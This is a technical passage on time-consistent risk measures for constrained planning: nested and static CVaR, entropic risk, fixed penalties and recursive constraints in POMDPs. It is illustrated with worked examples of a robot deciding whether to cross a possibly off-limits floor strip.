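The tape example has only one observation, but an agent that is learning a rule may revise its constraint posterior at every step. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, set out a nested recursion for this situation. The state is the ordinary state s together with the posterior μ over an unknown parameter θ. The agent treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. It averages over the noise that would remain if it knew θ, and it applies the risk measure only to its uncertainty about θ:

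V_t(s, μ) = min over a of ρ_μ( E[ cost + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) | θ ] )

Here μ′ is the posterior after Bayes' rule has taken in the new observation.

In the tape example, θ is whether the strip is off limits. After the robot finds tape, the scores are still 20 for X and 7 for Y. At the start, an off-limits strip contributes the full score because it always has tape, while a harmless strip contributes an eleventh of the score because it has tape one time in eleven. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth contains all of the 0.01 probability that the strip is off limits, plus 0.09 from the harmless case. Y therefore scores (0.01 × 7 + 0.09 × 7/11)/0.1 = 1.27, and X scores 3.64. The robot still turns back, but the scores are much lower than 7 and 20 because the recursion doesn't guard against the bad luck of finding old tape on a harmless strip.

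Being cautious only about the rule also makes reversals rarer in this example. If the robot applies CVaR once to its uncertainty about the rule, with α = 0.1, it scores X at 2.33 and Y at 1.27 (lower is better), so it plans Y from the outset. It reverses its plan only when α is between about 0.49 and 0.53. At α = 0.5, it starts by planning X, which scores 0.756 against 0.764 for Y, but after seeing tape it switches to Y, which then scores 7 against 7.2 for X. Most of the original conflict arose because tape is rare, and its rarity is mostly due to noise.

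The recursion is hard to compute because a posterior can take infinitely many values. Lin and colleagues use families of distributions whose posteriors can be described by a few numbers, such as counts of wins and losses. They also use the fact that CVaR becomes an ordinary average once the thresholds are fixed. The value of a state is then the minimum over a set of functions of θ, each weighted by the posterior, as in standard methods for planning with hidden states. But with five actions and two possible observations, the exact set has 5 functions at the last stage, up to 125 at the stage before and up to 78,125 at the one before that. Their approximation keeps one function per action at each stage and adjusts one threshold per stage by gradient descent. They prove that the resulting value is never below the true one, but they can't bound the gap in general.

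They tested the method on two problems. In the first, a gambler plays six rounds and stakes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each. A win pays twice the stake and a loss forfeits it, so betting makes money on average if the chance of winning is above one third. The gambler doesn't know that chance but has records of ten earlier bets. In the second, a warehouse manager restocks over six periods without knowing the average demand. The table gives the mean result over 100 sets of records, with the variance in brackets.

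| Method | Winnings, 45% chance | Winnings, 55% chance | Warehouse cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.6, exact | 8.82 (9.92) | 17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.6, approximate | 8.26 (11.42) | 17.16 (6.50) | 83.55 (12.82) |
| Nested worst case | 2.38 (7.02) | 4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Single best estimate | 6.30 (26.46) | 17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| Distributionally robust | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.77 (0) |

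The single-estimate method uses the most likely value of the unknown parameter. The distributionally robust method assumes the worst distribution in a set fitted to the records, which in the gambler's case meant never betting. On average, nested CVaR did about as well as the single estimate or better, and its results varied much less with the records used. The approximation took 5 seconds instead of 66 on the betting problem, and 225 instead of 2,951 on the warehouse problem. With 100 earlier bets instead of ten, nested CVaR's advantage nearly vanished. At a 45% chance of winning, average winnings were then 9.45 with the single estimate and 9.26 with exact nested CVaR.

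Lin and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to time consistency. In 40 of the 100 runs at a 45% chance, the records were so unlucky that the single-estimate gambler never bet. The nested gambler also started by not betting, but began to bet after seeing how the rounds came out. This is a benefit of learning during the game, which neither rival method did. Testing whether nesting contributed anything would have required a comparison with a static CVaR planner that also updated its beliefs. The gambler could also see the result of every round without betting, whereas a robot that keeps off a strip of floor may never find out whether it was allowed there.

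### What a higher nested score means

Lin and colleagues also support nesting with an inequality for a problem with two decisions. The nested value is at least as high as the static one because the inner CVaR is never below the mean it replaces. They take this to illustrate a benefit of nesting, but a plan has the same costs and odds whichever measure is used to score it. X scores 20 by nested CVaR and 5.6 by static CVaR, and this difference doesn't make either measure a better guide. The inequality shows that the nested appraisal is at least as strict, but it would take a separate argument to show that stricter appraisal leads to better decisions.

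The inequality also depends on what counts as the static value. Suppose the robot will cross a strip that is off limits with probability 0.1, and the cost is 1 if the strip is off limits and 0 otherwise. Before the robot crosses, a camera reports whether the strip is off limits and is right 80% of the time. With α = 0.1, static CVaR over the one fixed rule is 1, because the off-limits case is exactly the worst tenth of outcomes.

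The nested score depends on the score after each possible camera report. An "off limits" report raises the posterior to about 0.31, which is more than enough to fill the worst tenth, so the score is 1. A "harmless" report lowers the posterior to about 0.027, and the score is 0.27. If the strip really is off limits, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.854. This is the nested score at the start, and it is lower than the static score of 1.

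The inequality still holds for the quantity in it, which is only about 0.25 here. That quantity averages over the possible rules again after the camera's report, as if one rule had produced the report and another might produce the cost. The nested score can therefore understate the static risk for an agent facing a single fixed rule, so a designer who has promised a static limit can't rely on a nested score below it.

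### A fixed rule treated as a changing one

In the theory of consistent choice, the gap between one fixed rule and a rule drawn afresh is called *rectangularity*. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) explains it with an example that amounts to two tosses of one biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody knows which. The cost is 100 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match, and the agent judges by the worse of the two possible coins.

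At the start both coins give the same chance of a mismatch, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the bet scores 48 and the agent prefers it to a certain cost of 50. After a head, the worse coin is the one that lands tails 60% of the time, so the bet scores 60. After a tail, the worse coin is the other one, and the bet again scores 60. The agent will therefore prefer the certain cost after the first toss, whichever way it lands.

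One can restore consistency by letting an adversary choose the coin separately for each toss and each earlier result. The two original probability distributions then become eight, and the bet scores 60 from the start. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains all such combinations. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used rectangularity in a 2003 paper, and Iancu and colleagues cite them among the developers of this way of enlarging a set.

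The enlarged set includes a coin that favours tails after a head and heads after a tail, which no coin with a fixed bias can do. Nested CVaR changes the robot's beliefs in the same way. The static adversary used its whole factor of 10 to make tape certain, but the nested adversary gets another factor of 10 at the tape and uses it to raise the probability that the strip is off limits from 10% to 100%. Together, the two factors multiply the probability of the worst outcome by 100.

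This can be a fair model if the rules may change between stages, or if each corridor has its own rule and the robot learns them one at a time. If there is only one rule and it never changes, the extra caution is harder to justify because it guards against something that cannot happen. One defense is that this is the smallest enlargement that consistency allows. Iancu and colleagues prove that, among consistent measures in a standard class called coherent, which includes CVaR, the rectangular version is the tightest upper bound on the original static score.

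For CVaR, this bound applies the worst case at every point in the journey that had a probability of 1 − α or less at the start. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and both branches of the tape example fall below it. A coherent measure that is consistent and never understates static CVaR must therefore be at least this strict, so it would consider only the worst outcome almost everywhere after the first piece of news.

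### Limits that move with the news

A designer may want to limit a risk measure rather than minimise it, but static limits can produce odd behaviour. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe an agent that incurs a first-stage cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability and must keep the variance of its total cost below 25. If the first cost is 10, the agent incurs another 10 later, for a total of 20. If the first cost is 0, it chooses a later cost of 20 over one of 10, because the total is then 20 in both cases and the variance is zero.

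They also give an example in which a CVaR limit rules out a plan at the start even though the plan would satisfy the limit in every state the agent could reach next. A smaller case has six equally likely outcomes in two groups, with costs of −1, −1, −1 in one group and 10, −12, −12 in the other. The CVaR limit is 0, and α = 2/3, so CVaR is the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes. In either group, the worst two of the three outcomes average −1, which is within the limit. But the worst four of all six are 10, −1, −1 and −1, which average 1.75, so the plan exceeds the limit at the start. The plan's nested CVaR at the start is −1, so it would be accepted under a nested CVaR limit.

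Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, minimise expected cost while a nested measure of a separate constraint cost d stays within a limit r. The limit becomes part of the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and also assigns a new limit r′(s′) to every state that might come next:

V(s, r) = min over a and r′ of { cost of a + Σ P(s′) V(s′, r′(s′)) }

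subject to d(s, a) + ρ(r′) ≤ r

Each new limit must be achievable by some plan from the state in question. This recursion provably gives the optimal plan, and the agent needs to remember only its current limit and state. In a small example with a machine that may break down, the agent pays for maintenance only when the limit is too tight to allow the risk of skipping it.

In the tape example, let d be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, let ρ be the mean, and let the limit be 0.05. The risk of plan X is then its probability of violation, which rises from 0.01 to 0.1 on the tape branch and would exceed the limit if it stayed at 0.05. But the robot can set a limit of 0.14 on the tape branch and 0.04 on the other, which keeps X within its limit throughout. These limits average to the original one, since 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.05.

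Those particular limits come from a formula in Chow and Pavone's other paper, which adds the change in the plan's nested risk to the old limit to get the new one. This keeps the safety margin, the gap between the limit and the plan's risk, at 0.04 at the start, after tape and after no tape. But the formula takes the optimal plan as given, so the agent still has to solve the recursion first.

The paper's main worked example contains an error. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1 and, whether they win or lose, then chooses to squander or save. After a win, squandering gives a satisfaction of 50 but makes bankruptcy certain, while saving gives 30 with a 5% chance of bankruptcy. After a loss, squandering gives 20 with a 40% chance of bankruptcy, and saving gives 10 with a 20% chance. The overall chance of bankruptcy must not exceed 30%. Chow and Pavone conclude that the person should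 save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12. But squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an average of 14 with a 28% overall chance of bankruptcy, so their recursion should select that plan.

The corrected answer is uncomfortable because it allows bankruptcy to be certain after a win, on the grounds that wins are rare. Imposing the same limit again at every belief, as the fourth view does, would forbid this. Nested CVaR can forbid it too. With ρ as CVaR at α = 0.1, plan X in the tape example has a risk of 1 after tape and so a risk of 1 at the start. It would fail any limit below 1, even though it breaks the rule on only 1% of journeys.

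Chow and Pavone note that assigning a new limit to every possible next state can be a large optimisation problem and generally isn't convex. They assume a finite number of states and leave problems with hidden information for later work. Adding the posterior to the state, as in the Bayesian recursion, would be a natural extension, but the number of possible beliefs could make the optimisation much harder.

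### How caution compounds

The most common objection to nested CVaR is that it averages over only the worst fraction α of outcomes at every stage, so over T stages the whole score can depend on outcomes with a probability of only α^T. With α = 0.1 and three stages, that probability is 0.001. Suppose an agent pays 100 if it gets bad news three times in a row, with a one in ten chance each time, and otherwise pays nothing. The mean cost is 0.1 and the static CVaR is 1, but the nested CVaR is 100.

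Iancu and colleagues prove that this example is as extreme as possible. When costs can't be negative, nested CVaR is at most α/α^T times static CVaR, and that factor is 100 here. With two stages the maximum is 10, and plan X's ratio is about 3.6 (20/5.6).

Only stages at which the agent learns something affect the score. Plan X would score 5.6 if the robot received no information until the end of its journey. The chance to see the tape on the way raises the score to 20, although the possible costs and their odds are the same. This can happen because nested CVaR doesn't depend only on the distribution of total cost, as Shapiro and Pichler point out. That is awkward for an agent that learns about its constraints, because better sensors can make the same plan look more dangerous. The mean, the worst case and the exponential measures of the third view avoid this problem.

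Compounding doesn't always raise the score, though. Iancu and colleagues give a counterexample with α = 3/4 and sixteen equally likely outcomes in four groups of four. In a simple version, every outcome in two of the groups costs 1, while each of the other two groups has two outcomes that cost 1 and two that cost 0. Static CVaR averages the worst twelve outcomes, which all cost 1, so it equals 1. The nested calculation first averages the worst three outcomes in each group, which gives 1 for two groups and 2/3 for the other two. It then averages the worst three of those four values to get 8/9, so the nested measure is less cautious here, as in the camera example.

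A designer might try to cancel the compounding with a larger α at each stage. For two stages, setting each α to the square root of 0.1, about 0.32, makes their product equal to the original 0.1. Iancu and colleagues show that the nested score then never exceeds the static one, and that in evenly branching two-stage problems with small α, this choice gives the closest lower bound of its kind. But a plan can meet a limit on the nested score and still exceed that limit on the static score. The larger α also doesn't restore the original choice in the tape example, where X would score 2.86 and Y 2.21. Iancu and colleagues find that the best lower bounds are closer to static CVaR than the best upper bounds in two-stage problems, but harder to compute over longer horizons.

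They also report a more practical complaint from managers they spoke to, who felt that nested measures could be too conservative. A nested score also has no simple meaning when viewed from the start. Anyone can check a static CVaR against the robots' logs, but a nested score generally doesn't correspond to the average cost of any group of journeys. The insurance reading gives it some meaning, but few designers could say what premium they would accept for cover against a future premium. A partial remedy is to choose the plan by the nested measure, then report the plan's static CVaR and probability of violation, both of which can be estimated by simulation.

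The effect of the conservatism on mean cost depends on the robot's alternatives. If the corridor is the only route, a nested robot behaves like a naive one. If the basement lift is available, the nested robot takes it, like Strotz's consistent planner, and its mean cost rises from 0.7 to 6.

### Weaker forms of consistency

One can reject nested CVaR and still want some agreement between today's score and tomorrow's. Roorda and Schumacher (2015), in *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, argue that the standard condition is too strong. In their example, a regulator sets a capital requirement from the worst 0.5% of outcomes each year. Nested over two years, the requirement can depend on outcomes with a probability of one in 40,000. They think the mistake is to reduce each future state to one number, since next year's requirement doesn't contain enough information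 to set a reasonable requirement today.

Their alternative, *sequential consistency*, concerns only whether a position is acceptable. A position that will be acceptable in every state tomorrow must be acceptable today, and the same rule applies to unacceptable positions. Static CVaR with the same α at every stage fails this test, as the example with six outcomes showed. Roorda and Schumacher describe measures that pass it with a chosen degree of caution for each period. The calculation still runs backwards, but for each state it carries scores for a range of caution levels instead of a single score.

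They also use a still weaker condition, *conditional consistency*, to derive the later measure from the first. A position is acceptable after some news if, for every event the agent can then observe, it would have been acceptable at the start with its cost set to zero outside that event. For measures like CVaR, this generalises Bayesian updating.

The condition is strict in the tape example. X's score after tape is the smallest payment, received only if the robot meets tape, that would make X acceptable at the start with a limit of 0. If the payment is below 20, the off-limits outcome still has a positive cost. The journeys without tape, which have a cost of 0, can fill the rest of the worst tenth, so CVaR is above 0. X's score is therefore 20. Y's score is 7 by the same method.

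The robot would then prefer Y at the tape, even though static CVaR ranked X above Y at the start. The weaker conditions limit how a plan can go from acceptable to unacceptable, but they don't require the ranking of two plans to stay the same. A designer who adopts them to avoid the compounding still has to decide which ranking the robot should follow when it reaches the tape.

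## Exponential risk measures and fixed penalties

On the third view, the reversal at the tape is a fault of CVaR, so the designer should replace CVaR with an exponential risk measure or a fixed penalty for each violation. The robot would then rank X and Y the same way both times and would need no rule for choosing between its earlier and later rankings.

### Entropic risk

The standard exponential measure is *entropic risk*. For a random cost Z, it is

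ρ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

where λ is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives high costs extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. With λ = 0.1, every extra 10 units of cost multiply an outcome's weight by about 2.7. Entropic risk approaches the mean as λ goes to 0 and the worst case as λ grows.

Applying entropic risk in stages gives the same score as applying it once. Let ρ_t(Z) be the entropic risk given what the agent knows at time t, and let E_t be the average given the same information. By definition, exp(λρ_t(Z)) = E_t[exp(λZ)], so

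ρ(ρ_t(Z)) = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λρ_t(Z)) ] = (1/λ) log E[ E_t[exp(λZ)] ] = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)] = ρ(Z)

The logarithm from the later stage cancels the exponential from the earlier one, and the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. The proof holds for any information, including evidence that changes the constraint posterior.

| | X at the start | Y at the start | X after tape | Y after tape |
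|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 6.31 | 7 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 7.33 | 7 |

In the tape example, a robot with λ = 0.05 plans to creep across and still prefers that plan when it meets the tape. A robot with λ = 0.1 plans to turn back and does so. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.085 both before and after the robot meets the tape. If r is a plan's score after tape, its score at the start is (1/λ) log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(λr)), which always rises with r, so the two scores rank plans in the same order. The same holds for any other probability of tape, so rare bad news no longer causes reversals.

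Comparing the formulas for CVaR and entropic risk helps to explain why only CVaR's ranking reverses. *DP for dynamic risk measures*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2026, gives both as the minimum over u of u plus an average penalty on Z − u. The penalty is (Z − u)⁺/α for CVaR and (exp(λ(Z − u)) − 1)/λ for entropic risk. Under both measures, the best u changes when the robot meets the tape. A new u changes which outcomes CVaR penalizes, but in entropic risk it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which can't change the ranking.

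### Why there are so few alternatives

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that entropic risk is essentially the only measure of this kind. Their theorem assumes monotonicity and the same conditions on zero costs and known costs that lead to nesting. The measure must also be *law invariant*, meaning that the score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost, and *relevant*, meaning that any possible loss scores above zero, however unlikely it is. If such a measure gives the same score in stages as it does all at once, it must be entropic risk for some λ, with the mean and the worst case as limits. (Negative values of λ, which favour risk, also qualify unless one rules them out separately.)

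The theorem concerns measures that must be consistent for every gamble, with fresh randomness at each stage, so CVaR may still cause no conflict on a particular tree. The proof builds large gambles out of small coin tosses. Law invariance and consistency imply that a toss unrelated to past events gets the same score whenever it takes place. With a suitable λ, entropic risk gives the toss that same score. A long run of tosses, stopped when the running total reaches chosen values, can approximate the distribution of any larger gamble, so the score of the small toss determines the scores of all larger gambles.

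If the measure must also be coherent, as CVaR is, doubling every cost must double the score. Kupper and Schachermayer show that only the mean and the worst case satisfy this requirement together with the other conditions. A designer who wants a measure between these two therefore has to give up one of those conditions.

One condition that could be dropped is the one on known costs. Without it, and with slightly stronger technical conditions, Kupper and Schachermayer get the whole family of expected utilities, in which the agent averages some increasing function of the total outcome. Forsyth's objective with a fixed threshold belongs to this family. An agent with an expected utility generally has to track its cost so far, because that cost can affect its attitude to further risk.

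Law invariance could also be relaxed. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show that Kupper and Schachermayer's result already holds with two periods and depends on ignoring when the agent receives information. They require equal scores only for costs that have the same distribution and reveal information in the same way over time. Under this weaker condition, a measure can apply any law-invariant measure at each stage to the next stage's score, so nested CVaR is allowed again.

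The theorem is therefore an argument against nested CVaR only if you think the timing of news shouldn't affect the score of a fixed plan. The tape example gives good reason to think so. If the robot will creep across regardless of what it sees, seeing the tape early harms neither the robot nor the floor. Early news helps only by allowing a better plan, and that plan's lower costs are already reflected in the cost distribution.

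### A fixed price for each violation

The other remedy replaces the limit on violations with a fixed penalty. The robot minimises its mean cost plus μ times its probability of violation, where the designer sets μ in advance. At the start, X scores 0.56 + 0.01μ and Y scores 0.7. After tape, X scores 5.6 + 0.1μ and Y scores 7. At both times, X is better if μ is below 14 and Y is better if it is above 14.

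The two rankings agree because the fixed penalty converts each violation into an amount added to a single total, and the robot minimises the mean of that total. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) explains that the mean satisfies Bellman's equations because it never falls when outcomes rise, scales with its units, and is the same whether computed in stages or all at once. In Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, a fixed penalty corresponds to the limit as λ goes to 0.

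This no longer works if the robot recalculates the price. A designer who starts with a limit δ can convert it into a price, known as a multiplier, by finding the μ ≥ 0 that maximises

min over plans of { mean cost + μ × (probability of violation − δ) }

With δ = 0.05, X starts with a 1% chance of violation, below the 5% limit, so the multiplier is 0. A robot that keeps this multiplier will cross when it meets the tape. If it solves the problem again at the tape with the same δ, X has a 10% chance of violation and the multiplier jumps to 14. X and Y then tie at 7, and the robot can meet the limit exactly by crossing with probability 0.5. If it can't randomise, it has to turn back. The new multiplier has the same effect as the new threshold that made the robot reverse under CVaR.

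A penalty per violation differs from a penalty on the probability of any violation if the robot can break the rule more than once. The designer then has to choose between penalizing every violation and penalizing only the first. Penalizing only the first requires the robot's state to include whether it has already broken the rule, or the probability that it has.

### What the designer gives up

Neither remedy directly caps the probability of violation. Suppose the penalty is 10. After tape, X scores 6.6 and Y scores 7, so the robot crosses. If it meets a hundred such strips in one day, each under a separate rule, it will cross them all and can expect to break about ten rules. Because the penalty for each violation is fixed, the robot does not become more careful as violations add up. A designer can try to choose a penalty that produces an acceptable violation rate in the expected conditions,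 but the rate may change abruptly as the penalty varies. In the tape example, the rate is 1% per journey at any penalty below 14 and zero at any above it, so no penalty alone produces a rate of 0.5%.

Entropic risk implies an upper bound on the probability of violation, but the bound can be very loose. If only a violation can bring the total cost to 20, the probability of violation is at most exp(λ(ρ − 20)), where ρ is the entropic risk at the start. For plan X, this bound is 38% with λ = 0.05 and 15% with λ = 0.1, although the true probability is 1%. Applying the same limit to entropic risk at every stage can also leave the robot with no permitted option. With λ = 0.05 and a limit of 5, this happens after tape, when both plans exceed the limit even though they were well within it at the start.

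Entropic risk also depends on the units of cost. Hau and colleagues note that a decision maker can prefer one option when the amounts are in dollars and another when they are in cents. Dividing λ by 100 restores the original preference, but the preference can also change when the stakes themselves change. If every cost in the tape example doubles and λ stays at 0.05, X scores 14.66 after tape and Y scores 14, so the robot switches from crossing to turning back. This matters for safety because the cost of breaking a rule is often a rough guess, and the exponential magnifies any error in it.

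Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, causes a related problem. Shrinking a cost by a factor γ has the same effect on choices as keeping the cost and shrinking λ by γ. Hau and colleagues therefore use λγ^t at step t. In terms of costs, their recursion is

V_t(s) = min over a of ρ_t[ cost of a + γV_{t+1}(s′) ]

where ρ_t is now entropic risk with λγ^t in place of λ. The agent becomes less cautious as time passes. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the robot turns back if it meets the tape within three steps and creeps across if it meets it later. This is consistent as long as the robot keeps count of its steps. If a new planning run resets the count to zero, λ returns to 0.1 and the robot may reverse its decision.

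The recursion can also keep λ constant, as in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025). This is time-consistent too, but it no longer gives the entropic risk of the discounted total. Without discounting, the recursion with constant λ does give the entropic risk of the total. Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément argue in *Optimality of Stationary Policies in Risk-Averse Total-Reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) that undiscounted totals may suit many risk-averse problems better.

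*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) removes the need to choose λ by hand. It takes the same tail fraction α as CVaR and is the minimum over λ of ρ(Z) + log(1/α)/λ. It is never lower than CVaR at the same α, and it scales with the units of cost. It isn't time consistent, because the best λ changes as new information arrives. But Hau and colleagues show that any plan that is optimal for EVaR is also optimal for entropic risk at some fixed λ. They find this λ by searching over a grid of values. The robot can then store it, much as a precommitted robot stores its threshold.

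### Entropic risk about the rule itself

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) applies entropic risk to both chance events and uncertainty about the model. Because entropic risk is the same whether it is computed in stages or all at once, the method can replace the set of possible models with a single model that uses their average transition probabilities. The paper tests the method on three simulated problems and scores the plans by EVaR at α = 0.01, where higher is better. On a population management problem, the method's plan scored −7,020, compared with −8,291 for a version that wrongly kept λ constant under discounting. The two versions did about equally well on the other two problems.

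However, this simplification assumes that a new model is drawn at every step, so the agent can't learn anything about the model during an episode. Suppose a robot will cross the same strip twice, with no feedback in between. The strip has a 0.1 probability of being off limits, in which case each crossing incurs a penalty of 10. With λ = 0.1, the averaged model treats the crossings as independent and gives a score of 3.17. The correct score for a single fixed rule is 4.94, because either both crossings are violations or neither is. Hau and colleagues leave fixed models to future work. The proof that stages don't matter still applies to fixed models, provided the agent keeps its posterior in the state.

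Other work applies the exponential only to uncertainty about the model and takes an ordinary average over chance events. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) also targets model uncertainty, and gives time consistency as one reason for choosing entropic risk. But entropic risk is no longer time consistent when the exponential applies only to model uncertainty.

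The tape example shows this with λ = 0.07. At the start, X has an average cost of 20 if the strip is off limits and 0.36 if it is harmless, because most harmless strips have no tape. The averages for Y are 7 and 0.64. The entropic risk over the two possible rules is 0.78 for X and 0.72 for Y, so the robot plans to turn back. Once it sees tape, the risk is 6.68 for X and 7 for Y, so it creeps across instead. The harmless case now costs 4 under X rather than 0.36, so the off-limits case is worse by a smaller margin and gets less extra weight. Unlike the reversal under CVaR, this one makes the robot take more risk than it planned.

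*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) covers risk measures that apply only to uncertainty about the model. It proves that if the model is fixed and the agent's state doesn't include what it has learned, dynamic programming works only for the worst case and the best case, among measures that are law invariant and never fall when outcomes improve. It fails even for the mean. In the paper's example, a process pays 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true mean is about 1.39, but the recursion gives 1.35 because it ignores that surviving one step is evidence of a high chance of surviving the next. Adding the posterior to the state corrects this for the mean, but the tape robot already has its posterior in the state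 and still reverses.

### Choosing the later measure to fit the plan

All these results assume that the designer first chooses a measure and then checks whether plans are consistent under it. Shapiro and Li instead start with a plan and fit the later measures to it.

The construction compares the given plan with each alternative in the outcomes where the given plan costs no more than the alternative. It scores the difference in cost over those outcomes and takes the highest score from these comparisons. The given plan scores 0 because its difference from itself is 0. No alternative can score less than 0, as long as each one costs at least as much as the given plan in some possible outcome.

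In the tape example, the construction can justify either plan. If the given plan is X, it uses the case where the strip is harmless, and X scores 0 while Y scores 3. If the given plan is Y, it uses the case where the strip is off limits, and Y scores 0 while X scores 13. It would even justify a third option, with a loss of 25 if the strip is harmless and 6 if it is off limits, because that option has the lowest loss of the three when the strip is off limits. After tape, the third option is worse than both X and Y by the mean, by CVaR with α = 0.1 and by the worst case.

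Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given plan and aren't law invariant. This kind of consistency shows little more than that no alternative does better than the plan in every outcome. It gives the robot no independent reason to keep to the plan at the tape.

Consistency is much harder to achieve if the later measure has to follow from the original one. Roorda and Schumacher (2012), in *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures*, prove that even a weak form of consistency between evaluations leaves at most one possible later measure for a given initial one. The designer therefore can't adjust the later measure to suit a plan. Entropic risk meets this requirement because its later measure uses the same λ, chosen before any evidence arrives. But consistency doesn't determine which λ to choose. Robots with λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 are both consistent,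 yet at the tape one crosses the strip and the other turns back.

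## Imposing the cost limit again at every belief

An entropic measure or a fixed penalty keeps the robot from reversing its plan, but neither caps the risk it may run once it has seen the tape. The fourth view adds that cap. A designer who sets δ = 0.05 may well mean that the robot should never knowingly accept more than a 5% chance of violation. After the robot sees tape, X has a 10% chance of violation, so the robot shouldn't cross. The nine journeys in ten without tape can't count in X's favour, because the robot isn't on one of them.

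A plan must therefore meet the limit at the start and again at every belief it could lead to. The robot can check this before it leaves, so it plans to turn back if it finds tape. This raises its mean cost from 0.56 to 0.7, but unlike the robot with nested CVaR, it still prefers the corridor to the basement lift.

### A limit that changes on the way

The conflict can arise even if the agent has nothing to learn. Moshe Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy for a problem with a limit on averages can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) set out the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A process settles permanently into one of three regimes. Regime 1 pays nothing, and the process spends 20% of its time in bad states. Regime 2 pays $10 a step, with little time in bad states. Regime 3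 pays $20 a step, with 10% of the time in bad states. With probability 1/2 the process enters regime 1, and otherwise the decision maker chooses between regimes 2 and 3. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

Choosing regime 3 would bring the expected share to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, above the 12.5% limit, so the decision maker has to choose regime 2. But someone who started at the choice point with the same limit would choose regime 3, which yields twice as much and stays within the limit. The decision maker rejects regime 3 only because the process might have spent time in regime 1, which is no longer possible.

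Averaging makes the limit too strict in this example, but it can also make it far too loose. Chong and colleagues' own example is the lottery winner who may squander or save, which Chow and Pavone attribute to Haviv. Chong and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the original plan is still optimal at a later state if one adjusts the limit there. Suppose the plan reaches that state with probability p and runs an average risk q everywhere else. If the original limit is L, the limit at that state becomes

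L + (L − q)(1 − p)/p

In Haviv's example this gives 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, which rules out regime 3. For the lottery, with L = 0.3, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, it gives 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit no longer restricts a winner's risk of bankruptcy. For the tape, with L = 0.05, q = 0 and p = 0.1, it gives 0.5, so a designer who asked for a 5% limit has in effect accepted a 50% chance of violation whenever there is tape. That chance rises as tape becomes rarer.

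Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every possible run. That would stop the lottery winner from squandering, but no plan could satisfy it in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end in regime 1. Chong and colleagues reply that a limit should cover only what a decision can still affect. If regime 1 is exempt, regime 3 is the best choice both from the start and at the choice point. A limit on every run would also stop an agent that is unsure of its constraints from ever crossing a strip that had even a tiny chance of being off limits, because it would be breaking the rule in one of the possible cases.

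### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in agents that learn as they act. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model for planning when the agent can't see the full state of the world and holds a belief about it instead. A constrained POMDP adds a limit on the total cost expected at the start.

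In their example, a rover has to drive through a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must not exceed 5. Before choosing a tunnel, the rover gets a reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time.

A bad reading raises the probability of rocks to 0.8, so tunnel A has an expected cost of 8. A good reading lowers the probability to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2. Each reading is equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 at the start. This is within the limit, and tunnel A has a higher reward, so the optimal plan is to take it whatever the reading. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel that it believes is probably rocky, although tunnel B is open and safe.

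Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It can also happen when the best plan for a constrained POMDP has to randomise between a course that exceeds the limit and a less rewarding one that stays below it, so that their average cost meets the limit. After the random choice, the agent may then knowingly be on the course that exceeds the limit. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) also warns that a limit applied only on average can allow an unlikely observation to lead to an extremely unsafe belief.

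Replanning doesn't solve the problem, as a simplified version of the cave shows. At the outset, the rover can take a bypass for a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 5, or it can drive up to the tunnels and get its reading, after which tunnel A gives a reward of 12. The plan to take tunnel A whatever the reading has a value of 12, so the rover passes up the bypass. If it then gets a bad reading and replans with the limit of 5, it has to give up tunnel A. On average, its reward is less than the 10 it could have had from the bypass. The naive robot made the same mistake when it turned down the lift.

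### Keeping an allowance

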